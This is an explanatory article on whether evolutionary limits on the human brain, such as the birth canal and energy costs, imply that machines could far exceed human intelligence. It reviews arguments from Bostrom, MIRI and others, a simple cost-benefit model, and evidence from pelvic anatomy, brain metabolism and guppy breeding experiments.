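# Do the evolutionary limits on brains imply that machines can far exceed human intelligence?

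## The argument from evolutionary constraints

The argument from evolutionary constraints starts from the biology of the human brain. Every human brain had to pass through a pelvis at birth, run on the food a person could find, grow from a single cell, and develop under genes that also have other functions in the body. Computers have none of these constraints. Many writers on the long-term prospects of artificial intelligence (AI) infer that human intelligence is not a natural upper limit and that machines could far exceed it.

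Headroom is the distance between human performance on a cognitive task and the best performance that a buildable machine could reach on it. It differs from task to task. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a short analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of noughts and crosses. People can already play it perfectly, so a machine could not get better results, though it could play faster or more cheaply. Choosing lunch from a menu has almost as little headroom, while the board game Go has much more. Headroom also depends on which human is used for comparison, because no single person matches the best performer at every task.

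### Natural selection and constraints

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when their carriers leave more surviving offspring. It favours intelligence only through its effect on the number of offspring. If a slightly cleverer animal needs so much more food that it raises fewer young, selection favours the duller one. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) give the example of bats that hunt in open surroundings. These bats need a lot of food but not much thought, and their brains are small for their bodies. Brains have shrunk as well as grown during evolution, as the Cambridge neurobiologist Simon Laughlin remarks in TechRadar's *Humanity may have hit the pinnacle of evolution*.

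*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay that defends the argument, points out that a likeable person in a group can benefit from other people's intelligence without being very intelligent. Selection in humans may therefore sometimes have favoured social skill at the expense of general reasoning.

An evolutionary constraint is a condition that a brain had to meet because it evolved in a living body. Many constraints involve a trade-off, in which improving one trait worsens another. For example, a wider pelvis would let a larger head through at birth but is usually thought to make walking harder. A constraint is binding if loosening it would change the outcome. If a shortage of food stopped heads from growing well before they became too big for the birth canal, then the pelvis was not a binding constraint, and a wider one would not have increased intelligence.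 Physical limits differ from evolutionary constraints because they apply to machines as well as brains.

Evolution is also limited because selection favors a change only if it helps immediately. This can leave a species at a local optimum, where no small change improves a design even though a very different one may be better. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. People might well be healthier without one, but a smaller appendix seems to become infected more easily than a larger one, so shrinking it gradually would make people worse off before it disappeared.

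### The premises and their history

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Evolutionary constraints limited human intelligence.
2. Machines are free of those constraints.
3. Removing the constraints would add a great deal of intelligence.
4. Designers can find and build the designs that this opens up.

Therefore, buildable machines can far exceed human intelligence.

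Most statements of the argument are much shorter. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of human extinction through AI, makes nearly the whole case in three sentences. It says that the birth canal "can only widen so much before hindering bipedal locomotion", which held back the evolution of larger brains, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. That is a fair comparison of how hard it is to enlarge the two kinds of hardware, but it leaves open how much intelligence the extra hardware would add, which is usually the weakest part of the argument. AI Impacts, which considers superhuman AI very likely, says it has "not seen a careful accounting" of how far AI could surpass human performance.

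Machines are free of the limit that the birth canal places on human brain size, but their operators still have to pay for electricity, remove heat and find training data. A design can also be physically possible without anyone being able to build it. AI Impacts gives the example of the water that went over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes. That exact arrangement of water is physically possible, since it has just occurred, but people may never be able to reproduce it deliberately. The group doubts that minds are like this, chiefly because existing AI methods already produce systems with many human-like abilities.

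Bostrom and Sandberg had listed the birth canal and the brain's energy needs in 2008, but they were writing about improving human beings. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in the early 2010s, applied the same facts to machines in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book. He wrote that human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence" but a temporary marker, which evolution left where it did because of constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. He then listed the advantages machines could have. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or less, and a machine can transmit them about four million times faster. The brain cannot quickly perform a computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in a row, so it relies on doing many things at once, whereas a computer can do both long sequences and parallel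 work. Hardware can fill a building, and software, unlike neurons, can be open to inspection and editing. These are mostly advantages in the parts, and Muehlhauser's evidence that better parts make a better reasoner was machines' record at arithmetic, along with a forecast about chess and driving.

Three years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added a separate argument. Humans, he suggested, are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", having filled that niche because they got there first. If civilisation began as soon as some species was barely clever enough for it, there is no reason to expect that species to be as intelligent as biology allows. This is a good argument against a ceiling exactly at human level, but it doesn't show how far above human level the real ceiling is. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading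 group's guide to the book's third chapter, Bostrom accepts that nobody knows how smart a biological or an artificial mind can be, but he is confident that the artificial one can be much smarter.

Later versions of the argument listed more constraints. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes cell count, energy, signalling speed, memory capacity and the reliability of components, among others, and judges it very likely that systems without some or all of these constraints could reason much better than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the boldest claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book lists ways in which brains fall short of physical limits, and its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, asserts that machines could get near the limit in every one of them. That is a large step,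 because a gap between brains and physical limits shows that better designs may exist, but not whether engineers will find them.

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their case more on what digital computers can do, such as copy a mind exactly, than on the constraints under which brains evolved. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least for collectives of AIs, and expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing to determine how intelligent it becomes.

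Some arguments that machines can far exceed human intelligence do not depend on evolution. Carlsmith also cites differences in ability among people and among species, and tasks at which machines already match or beat humans. An earlier Google DeepMind document, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adopts a "no human ceiling" assumption, partly on the grounds that there is no principled argument for a ceiling. These reasons would hold even if no constraint on the brain had ever limited human intelligence, so they cannot show that any constraint did.

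Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence is a single quantity and asks what evidence shows that humans are not already at the maximum. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, holds that strength in one ability makes a mind weaker in another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* describes work by the psychologist Thomas Hills, who finds that trade-offs arise not only from the pelvis, which limits head size at birth, but also within cognition. For example, drugs that sharpen attention often help only people who start with poor attention, and can make others perform worse. Jacob Cannell calculates that the brain already runs close to its physical limits.

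### Why an evolved trait may be improvable

Even if evolution is blind, people may not be able to do better. Promising medical interventions often backfire. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore begin with the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if a proposed change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? They accept three kinds of answer.

The trade-offs may have changed. Ancestral humans were often short of food, and a difficult birth could kill mother and child. People in rich countries now have plenty to eat and can deliver babies by caesarean section, so a slightly longer period of brain growth in infancy might be worth having today even if it was once ruinous. This answer works only if we know what the trade-off was. For example, stimulants that reduce sleep would be attractive if sleep only saved energy, but sleep has other functions that biologists understand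 poorly and that abundant food doesn't replace.

Human values may also differ from what natural selection favors. Contraception, for example, serves its users' goals but reduces their number of offspring. Mathematical ability could be another example. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, the later version of the chapter, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) note that there was hardly any selection specifically for formal mathematics or literacy, so fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve both. If that is right, the room for improvement should be largest on the tasks that mattered least to hunter-gatherers, which include much of science.

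Selection may instead have been unable to produce the trait, even where it would have raised fitness. Cells cannot make diamond teeth or high-performance silicon chips. Selection may also have been stuck at a local optimum, while an engineer, who can start from a goal and work backwards, might reach a better design. There may also have been too little time. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations to spread from one in ten thousand members of a population to half of them, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

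Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about this last kind of answer, because it fails if evolution could have reached the same result by other means. Cells cannot make silicon chips, which explains why brains don't contain them but not why neurons don't compute more than they do. Even a good answer to the challenge removes only one reason to expect failure, and the proposal may still fail for another.

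The heuristic was meant for improving people with drugs or genetic changes, and it loses some of its force when applied to machines. Bostrom and Sandberg compare improving a human being to fitting a car with new tyres for icy roads, which takes far less skill than designing the car. Someone building an artificial mind has no finished brain to adjust. The heuristic therefore helps to show that constraints may have limited intelligence, but it gives much less support to the claim that designers can find what evolution missed.

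### Headroom of different kinds

"Far more intelligent" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support the others. Bostrom's book distinguishes minds that are faster, minds that consist of many cooperating minds, and minds of higher quality. Energy efficiency should also be considered, because scarce food is one of the evolutionary constraints on brains.

The most striking difference is in speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that imitating one nerve impulse takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, which would still make the machine 10,000 times faster. They offer this as an illustration of what physics permits. It leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that took many more steps. At that speed,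 a mathematician would complete a forty-year career in about 35 hours, but would prove the same theorems, and any experiment in the outside world would take as long as before.

Brains cannot be copied, so each person has to learn from the beginning. The owner of a trained AI can duplicate it along with everything it has learned, and Genewein and colleagues add that identical copies can pool what they learn afterwards. How much the copies help depends on whether the work can be divided among them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where a person running ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one.

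Most people mean quality when they call somebody intelligent, and it is the hardest of these to measure. For Bostrom, a mind of higher quality can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do work that other animals cannot. Quality has no obvious unit, so "ten times the quality" has no settled meaning, unlike "ten times the speed", and comparing transistors with neurons does not give it one.

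A whole human body runs on about 100 watts, and MIRI grants that computer hardware is currently far less energy-efficient than the brain. Genewein and colleagues list higher energy use as a possible drawback of digital machines, because analogue computation could in principle use less. *But won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, presents the brain's efficiency as encouraging for AI because it proves that a general intelligence can run on so little power, and makes the same point about learning from little data. This proves only that machines could match the brain's efficiency. Scarce food may well have kept brains small, but it also favoured efficient ones, so removing that constraint gives no reason to expect machines to be more efficient than brains.

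### A binding constraint with little behind it

A simple model shows how a constraint can be fully binding even though removing it would bring only a modest gain. Suppose that a brain of size x adds a·ln(x) to an animal's number of surviving offspring, where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a fixed number. Returns then diminish, since each doubling of brain size adds the same amount. Suppose also that the food a brain needs and the risks it brings reduce the number of surviving offspring by c for each unit of size, or c·x in total.

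Selection pushes brain size, x, towards the value that maximizes a·ln(x) − c·x. At that value, the marginal benefit of a larger brain, a/x, equals the marginal burden, c, so the best size is a/c.

If c falls to c/2, perhaps because food is more plentiful, the best size doubles to 2a/c, which shows that c was limiting the brain's size. The benefit rises from a·ln(a/c) to a·ln(2a/c), an increase of a·ln(2), or about 0.69a. That increase can be small relative to the total. If the smallest useful brain is one unit and the original best size is 1,000 units, the benefit rises from 6.9a to 7.6a, so doubling the brain's size adds only about a tenth to the benefit.

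| Cost per unit falls by a factor of | Best size grows by a factor of | Benefit rises by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.69a |
| 10 | 10 | 2.3a |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9a |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8a |

In this example, cost must fall a thousandfold to double the original benefit. Machines may achieve a reduction that large, so the model does not rule out large gains, but those gains would require a lot of hardware.

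The model treats the pelvis as a cap on x. A cap above a/c has no effect. If the cap is nine tenths of a/c, removing it lets the brain grow by 11 per cent, to a/c, where the cost of food becomes the binding constraint. The benefit rises by about 0.105a and the cost by 0.1a, for a net gain of 0.005a. When several constraints are close together, the main effect of removing one is that the next becomes binding.

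All of this assumes that the benefit grows logarithmically with size. If the benefit were a·√x instead, halving the cost would quadruple the best size and double the benefit. The argument from evolutionary constraints doesn't establish which curve is right, and the curve for offspring need not be the same as the one for proving theorems or designing drugs. For example, a forager with twice the brain might have been a far better mathematician but raised scarcely any more children.

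## Pelvic anatomy and fossils: does birth limit the size of the human brain?

The birth canal is the best-known example of an evolutionary constraint on the brain. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn coined the term "obstetrical dilemma" for the conflict between walking upright and giving birth to large-headed babies. He thought natural selection had eased this conflict by delaying part of the brain's growth until after birth. Human babies therefore have heads small enough to fit through the birth canal, but they are helpless for months.

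People who argue that birth held human intelligence back, as MIRI does, usually cite only the first half of Washburn's idea. The second half weakens their argument, because if a brain can keep growing after birth, the birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head. Its effect on the adult brain then depends on how much growth can be delayed until after birth and what disadvantages the delay brings.

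### The mother's energy supply

Human pregnancy is long for a primate, although Washburn's solution implies that it is unusually short. In *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (altriciality means being undeveloped at birth), Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) found that it lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's weight. The newborn's brain is also 47 per cent larger than a newborn gorilla's. Human babies seem to arrive early only in comparison with adults, because their brains are less than 30 per cent of adult size, against about 40 per cent in newborn chimpanzees.

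Dunsworth and colleagues then worked out how much more room a human baby would need if its brain were 40 per cent of its adult size at birth. The brain would measure about 640 cubic centimetres instead of 350 to 400, and widening the birth canal by less than 3 centimetres would make enough room. The extra width is small because volume grows with the cube of width, so a head a fifth wider holds about 70 per cent more. Some women already have pelvises that large. In walking and running trials with 15 men and women, a wider pelvis did not increase the leverage against which the hip muscles had to work.

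One hypothesis is that the mother's energy supply, rather than her pelvis, limits the length of pregnancy. People can sustain only a limited rate of energy use for months, and the proposed ceiling for pregnancy is about 2.1 times a woman's resting rate before she conceived. Under this hypothesis, labour begins when the growing fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply. According to an announcement from the University of Rhode Island, even one extra month of pregnancy would take mothers past their limit. If this is right, a wider pelvis would not have led to newborns with bigger brains.

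The ceiling, however, came from a study of only 12 British women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, pooled 12 studies of 303 women in eight countries. In four of the studies, average energy use passed the supposed ceiling by the 36th week. Across all 12 studies, it rose steadily until the end of pregnancy. For the fetus to reach the ceiling at 40 weeks, its energy needs would have to almost double in the last four weeks, and it would weigh 4.9 kilograms at birth, whereas the babies in these studies averaged 3.35 kilograms. Energy use also varied widely between groups of women, while the length of pregnancy varied little.

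The pooled studies used different methods, and two had no measurements from before pregnancy, so Cordey and colleagues used averages from other countries for those. Even so, a fixed ceiling that sets off labour now looks unlikely. That doesn't mean that the pelvis determines when birth happens. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues defend a broader version of Washburn's idea in *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023), but they accept that human pregnancy is not cut short. They expect that the size of the fetus, the mother's energy supply and the size of the canal evolved together, since all three have to be compatible.

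### Why the canal is not wider

If 3 centimetres would make such a difference, something must have kept a wider canal from evolving. Grunstra and colleagues emphasise the pelvic floor, the muscles and connective tissue that close the bottom of the pelvis and support the organs above. Women with larger canals have a higher risk of incontinence and of prolapse, in which organs sink out of place. These conditions are often treatable today but were probably very harmful in the past.

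Grunstra and colleagues also think that walking still matters. They reanalysed 348 trials of 23 women in a computer model of muscles and bones, and found that the hip muscles used slightly more energy in women with wider hips, even after allowing for weight, height and speed. Earlier studies had found no such effect, but living women may not differ enough to reveal one. Gildee and Kramer (2026), in *Testing the limits*, point out that assessing an evolutionary constraint requires examining body forms outside the range found in the species. Cordey and colleagues raise a further difficulty with these tests, which is that Washburn was mainly concerned with the shortening of the hip bone, not the width of the pelvis.

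Evidence from the UK Biobank, a large health database, suggests that both walking and the pelvic floor help limit the width of the birth canal. According to the summary in *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis*, people with wider canals walked more slowly and had more hip arthritis. People with narrower canals had fewer pelvic floor disorders but more obstructed labour and emergency caesareans. These are correlations in a modern population, and hip arthritis mostly comes too late in life to have much effect on how many children someone has.

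Neanderthals are a useful comparison because their babies also had large brains but their pelves were shaped differently. Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, digitally reconstructed the pelves of a young woman from Spain and an 18-month-old child from Syria. They compared the child with 34 modern infants, and the woman and two other adult Neanderthals with 112 modern people. Women had larger pelvic canals than men in both groups, by a similar degree. The two groups differed much more in the parts of the pelvis involved in walking, where Neanderthals had shorter levers for the muscles that swing the leg forwards and back. Modern women's wider canals did not come with hip joints set further apart, although the usual version of the dilemma predicts that they would. Part of the extra room comes from smaller heads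 on the thigh bones.

Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that the main conflict, for at least the past several hundred thousand years, may have been between childbirth and support of the pelvic floor. The evidence is indirect because pelvic floors do not fossilise, and the sample of three adults is very small.

The harm from a wider canal seems to increase gradually, whichever function it affects, whereas a baby that doesn't fit may die along with its mother. In the "cliff-edge" model of this trade-off, larger newborns survive better, up to the size at which they get stuck. Babies and pelves both vary, so the population does best when the average baby is fairly close to that size, even though a few babies then get stuck. In this model the canal limits the size of newborns, because larger babies would do better if they had more room. But they would do better because they were bigger and sturdier,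 and they wouldn't necessarily become more intelligent adults.

### Tight births in other mammals

The belief that human birth is uniquely tight owes much to a diagram based on measurements that the primatologist Adolph Schultz published in 1949. He measured every species from the top of the sacrum, the bone at the back of the pelvis, to the pubic bone at the front. The birth canal is often tightest there in women, but other primates have a higher sacrum, and their canals are narrowest further down.

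Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, repeated the comparison using three-dimensional models of 130 adult females from 29 species, together with the head measurements of 40 newborns. They divided the area of the newborn's head by the area of the largest ellipse that fits into the entrance of the canal, so a ratio above 1 means that the head is larger than the opening. Humans have the tightest fit of any ape, because their newborns have large heads and their canals are small for their body size. Yet the ratio is 1.87 in a species of tamarin and 1.92 in squirrel monkeys, whose newborns' heads are therefore almost twice as large as the opening. (Another team had found chimpanzees about as tight as humans, but it measured lower in the canal, where the bones may move apart during labour.)

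Squirrel monkeys can give birth because their pelvic ligaments loosen and the hip bones separate during labour, which doubles the area of the opening. This lowers the ratio to 0.96, so the head can just pass. The size of the pelvis at rest therefore does not set a fixed limit on the size of a newborn's head. Such births can still be dangerous, and in one captive colony 16 per cent of infants were stillborn. But a tight fit does not always mean a high death rate. Japanese macaques also have a fairly tight fit, yet no mother in a group observed for 27 years died in childbirth.

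Difficult births are also common well beyond the primates. In *Humans are not unique*, Grunstra (2026) reviewed the evidence and found records of them in 16 of the 19 orders of placental mammals, and in the wild in eight. They occur even in whales and sea cows, which have no complete bony pelvis. In one wild colony of fur seals, difficult births caused 16 per cent of the deaths of adult females during the breeding season. In three hunter-gatherer societies, pregnancy and birth accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the deaths of women of childbearing age. Observers rarely see wild births, and definitions of a difficult one differ, so we cannot use these figures to rank species. But dangerous births are not evidence that brain size has reached a limit, since seals and deer have them because they bear large young, regardless of brain size.

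### Brain growth before and after birth

A limit on the size of a newborn's head could still limit the adult brain if newborn and adult brain sizes had to stay in proportion as species evolved. They are nearly proportional across most primates, so a species with twice the adult brain size of another has about twice the newborn brain size.

Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, compared 140 species of placental mammals and found that humans depart from this primate pattern because their adult brains are larger than expected, not because their newborn brains are smaller. Most of the extra growth takes place after birth. Whales and dolphins provide another test because their newborns don't have to pass through a complete ring of bone. If such a ring usually kept newborn brains small, whales and dolphins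 should have large newborn brains relative to their adult brains. Gómez-Robles and colleagues found no difference in this ratio between them and their hoofed relatives, but the study included only six species of whales and dolphins, so it could have missed a small difference.

Fossils suggest that our ancestors relied on brain growth after birth before they had large brains. Australopithecines, which walked upright in Africa between about four and two million years ago, had adult brains of roughly 400 grams, close to those of apes. In *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation*, Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues (2024) used measurements from 131 births at a hospital in Marseille to predict which australopithecine births would have succeeded. They combined six pelvis reconstructions, made from the bones of three females, with fetal heads of three sizes.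 Births of babies with 145- or 180-gram brains failed in all six pelves. Births of babies with 110-gram brains, about a quarter of the adult size, succeeded in three.

The method is rough. The three successes were narrow, with estimated chances of 53 to 63 per cent, and they depend on how the bones are put together. Of three reconstructions of the skeleton Lucy, only one lets the smallest head through. Many of the Marseille women had also been scanned because doctors already suspected a problem. If the result is right, though, the canal was already tight when brains were the size of an ape's, and adult brains then more than tripled in size, so the canal did not limit the adult brain much.

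If a newborn's brain is 375 cubic centimetres and 28 per cent of its adult size, the adult brain will be roughly 1,340 cubic centimetres. If the birth canal let through the brain of 640 cubic centimetres that Dunsworth and colleagues considered, and the percentage stayed the same, the adult brain would be roughly 2,290 cubic centimetres.

| Assumption about growth after birth | Adult brain (cubic centimetres) | Increase |
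|---|---|---|
| It multiplies the newborn's brain by the same factor as now | about 2,290 | 70 per cent |
| It adds the same volume as now | about 1,600 | 20 per cent |
| It stops at the same adult size | 1,340 | none |

The first row assumes proportional growth, which humans no longer follow, so 70 per cent is probably much too high. In the last row, a wider canal makes the baby more capable but does not change the adult. Even the larger increases would require the mother and child to find more food, and a larger brain adds less to intelligence than its size suggests, as later sections discuss.

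### The price of helplessness

Frémondière and colleagues mention that growth after birth requires richer milk, more carrying and help from other members of the group. These burdens could have limited the size of the adult brain even though the birth canal did not do so directly. How large they were depends partly on how immature human newborns are.

Human newborns seem very immature when judged by brain size. An essay in Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, notes that babies reach 40 per cent of adult brain size at about seven months, so pregnancy would have to last about 16 months for human newborns to match newborn chimpanzees on this measure. Gómez-Robles and colleagues compared stages of brain development instead, and calculated that a pregnancy of 10.7 months would be enough to match the great apes. During human evolution, only 13 of 215 events in brain development moved from one side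 of birth to the other. Most of the 13 are the points when nerve fibres in some part of the brain begin to gain their insulating coat.

Much of a baby's helplessness is physical. In tests of 25 traits during the first month of life, captive chimpanzees differed clearly from human babies only in muscle tone. According to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, human infants are advanced on many cognitive measures even though they develop movement late.

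Other animals also start life undeveloped and grow large brains. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports that birds that hatch undeveloped and are fed by their parents end up with larger brains for their size than birds that hatch ready to feed themselves. Among large-brained mammals, bears are born with an especially small share of their adult brain size. If the human adult brain doubled and the newborn's stayed the same, the newborn would have about 14 per cent of its adult brain size. The birth canal would not prevent this, but children would probably need care for longer, and parents who spend more years on each child can raise fewer of them. Helplessness and the food supply are therefore more plausible limits on the adult brain than the width of the pelvis.

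### What caesarean birth can and cannot show

Caesarean section lets a baby bypass the birth canal, so a head too large for the canal need not be fatal. Babies who would once have died can now grow up and have children. Grunstra expects that this has weakened selection against large babies and narrow pelves, and that births in which the baby doesn't fit will slowly become more common.

Caesarean delivery cannot show how intelligent people would have become without the constraint of the birth canal. The operation does not enlarge the brain, and it has been safe for only a few generations. Even a rise in the number of babies too large for the canal could have another cause. When living conditions improve quickly, babies grow larger, but their mothers' pelvises developed under poorer conditions. The caesarean rate is also a poor guide, because it rises with wealth and doctors perform some of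 the operations for financial or legal reasons. For the same reasons, we would learn little about the canal by comparing the test scores of children born by caesarean with those of other children.

Pet breeding comes closer to a real experiment. French bulldogs and Persian cats have high rates of caesarean birth because their skulls are so broad, and caesareans have let breeders produce heads that difficult births would otherwise have selected against. But breeders chose these animals for their short faces, so the breeds don't show what would happen if selection favoured larger brains.

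## Energy measurements and breeding experiments: what a larger brain costs

A larger brain needs more food throughout an animal's life, whereas it has to fit through the birth canal only once. The brain's energy use is also easier to study than the pelvis of an extinct species. Researchers can measure how much sugar and oxygen a brain uses, compare species, and breed animals for larger brains to see what the animals lose in exchange.

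### The brain's energy budget

An adult human brain uses about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. This is about a fifth of the body's resting energy use, though the brain makes up only 2 per cent of body weight. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that most mammals devote 3 to 4 per cent of their resting energy to the brain, and monkeys and apes about 8 per cent. *The atlas of StW 573*, a study of an australopithecine neck bone, puts the share at 27 per cent in humans and 9.7 per cent in chimpanzees. By those figures, a human brain uses about 420 kilocalories a day and a chimpanzee's about 130, so our ancestors needed nearly 300 more kilocalories a day to support brains like ours.

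Children's brains use a far larger share of the body's energy than adults' brains do. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Leonard and colleagues used existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose, the sugar that provides nearly all the brain's energy, the brain uses from birth to adulthood. Its use peaks in childhood, at a rate equal to 66 per cent of the body's resting energy use and 43 per cent of a child's daily energy needs. Older estimates put the brain's share of resting energy at 87 per cent in newborns and 44 per cent in five-year-olds. The estimates differ on when the share is highest, but in both, a young child's brain accounts for roughly half or more of resting energy use.

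The brain uses most of its energy for signalling and for keeping neurons ready to signal. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) breaks this energy use down by type of tissue. In grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other), signalling uses about 70 per cent of the energy, and the synapses alone use 49 per cent. The rest maintains the cells and the resting voltage across their membranes. In white matter, which is mostly long insulated fibres, signalling uses only 18 per cent and maintaining resting voltages uses 58 per cent.

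Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than a brain at rest. The difference is one watt, or about 1 per cent of the whole body's resting use. An animal therefore can't save much food by thinking only when it needs to. It has to feed a large brain all the time, even during a famine, when the brain may be of no use.

Scarce food also seems to have limited how much neurons signal. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* describes work by the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, who points out that a neuron could fire at most about 500 times a second and would transmit the most information at 250. The average rate in the brain is about 4 times a second. We can estimate what this low rate saves by dividing each second into 500 slots, in each of which the neuron either fires, with probability p, or stays silent.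 Each slot can carry at most −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Firings per second | Most information per second | Information per firing |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 500 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | about 34 bits | about 8.4 bits |

At 4 firings a second, the neuron has about a fifteenth of its maximum capacity, but it fires only about a sixtieth as often as it would at that maximum. Padamsey concludes that neurons evolved to transmit as much information as possible for each unit of energy, and he puts the best rate for this below 10 firings a second. This is good evidence that energy constrained the design of neurons. It suggests that neurons could transmit more information if they had more energy, but nobody knows how much better a person would reason if every neuron could transmit fifteen times as much. Sparse firing may also have advantages besides saving energy.

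### Where the energy came from

People at rest use no more energy per kilogram of body weight than would be expected of a mammal with a much smaller brain. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed an explanation, the expensive-tissue hypothesis. They suggested that a better diet let our ancestors digest their food with a smaller gut. Because the gut, like the brain, uses a lot of energy, shrinking it freed energy for the brain.

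The hypothesis predicts that species with larger brains have smaller guts. Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024) review tests of this prediction in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*. Studies of some fish, frogs and toads found the trade-off, but comparisons across species of birds, bats and mammals did not. The mammal study, by Navarrete and colleagues in 2011, is the most damaging to the hypothesis because it included primates and also examined the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys and spleen. Larger brains went with smaller fat reserves, but there was little sign of a trade-off with the gut or any of these other organs.

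Fat uses little energy, about 4.5 kilocalories per kilogram per day, compared with 240 for the brain. Navarrete and colleagues suggested that fat and brains are alternative ways to survive a bad season, because an animal can either live on its reserves or be clever enough to find food. Muscle may matter as well. Aiello and Wheeler had ruled it out because a kilogram of muscle at rest uses only 13 kilocalories a day. But muscle makes up 30 to 40 per cent of a human body, so in total it uses about as much energy as the brain at rest, and far more during exercise. Among ten non-human primate species, those with larger brains had less muscle.

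Biologists have therefore moved to a broader hypothesis, in which a species can offset the energy used by a large brain by reducing various other tissues. It fits the evidence better but is harder to refute, because a species with a large brain and a normal gut may use less energy on something else.

Bezerra and colleagues were the first to test the broader version in humans. They measured the brains, organs, muscle and fat of 70 young women of South Asian ancestry in London. Because organ size is an imperfect guide to how much nourishment an organ has received, they used several measurements to estimate the body's underlying investment in the brain and in lean tissue. They used a statistical method designed to separate cause from association. Greater investment in the brain appeared to reduce investment in lean tissue, with an estimated effect of −0.41, but the 95 per cent confidence interval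 ran from −1.13 to 0.23 and so included no effect. The estimate for fat was even less certain. In a more conventional version of the model, the estimate for lean tissue became slightly positive.

A trade-off would have been hard to detect in this test because most of the women were university students who had plenty to eat, and because the gut, the organ in the original hypothesis, moves too much for a clear scan. Even a definite result would not have shown whether the trade-off was inherited or developed as each woman grew up.

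Measurements of glucose use show directly how much energy the brain needs, so that figure holds even if the expensive-tissue hypothesis is wrong. Our ancestors may have obtained more food, by hunting, cooking or sharing, and saved little energy elsewhere in the body. If brains grew because food became more plentiful, then food had been limiting their size. But brains might also have grown because intelligence had become more useful, for instance once people had language and tools, and it's hard to tell from fossils which explanation is right.

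### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding experiments can show what happens when selection acts on brain size alone, which comparisons between species can't do because species differ in so many other ways. The best known experiment uses guppies, small freshwater fish that reproduce quickly.

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues began with three separate stocks of guppies, each of 75 breeding pairs descended from wild fish in Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed before dissecting both parents. *A larger brain confers a benefit* describes how they compared each brain with the weight expected for a fish of that length. They bred the next generation of the large-brained line from the young of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their length, and the next generation of the small-brained line from the young of the 15 pairs with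 the smallest. By the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons.

The large-brained fish had smaller guts, as Aiello and Wheeler would have predicted, and produced fewer offspring. This is much stronger evidence of a trade-off than any comparison between species, because the researchers changed brain size themselves and found the same effects in independent lines.

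The benefits to the fish are less clear. Large-brained females did better in the original learning test, but the biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that this showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In a later experiment, large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports no such advantage among 96 females of the seventh generation, in a task where the rewarded choice kept changing. A brain about 15 per cent larger seems to help with some kinds of learning and make no detectable difference to others.

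In a tank with regular meals and no predators, a guppy has little use for extra intelligence, so the drawbacks of a large brain are easier to see than the benefits. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* describes a test with predators, in which a large brain helped females survive. The best brain size for a guppy therefore depends on where it lives. A wild population may be close to the best size for its own river, even though fish with smaller brains would have more young in a laboratory.

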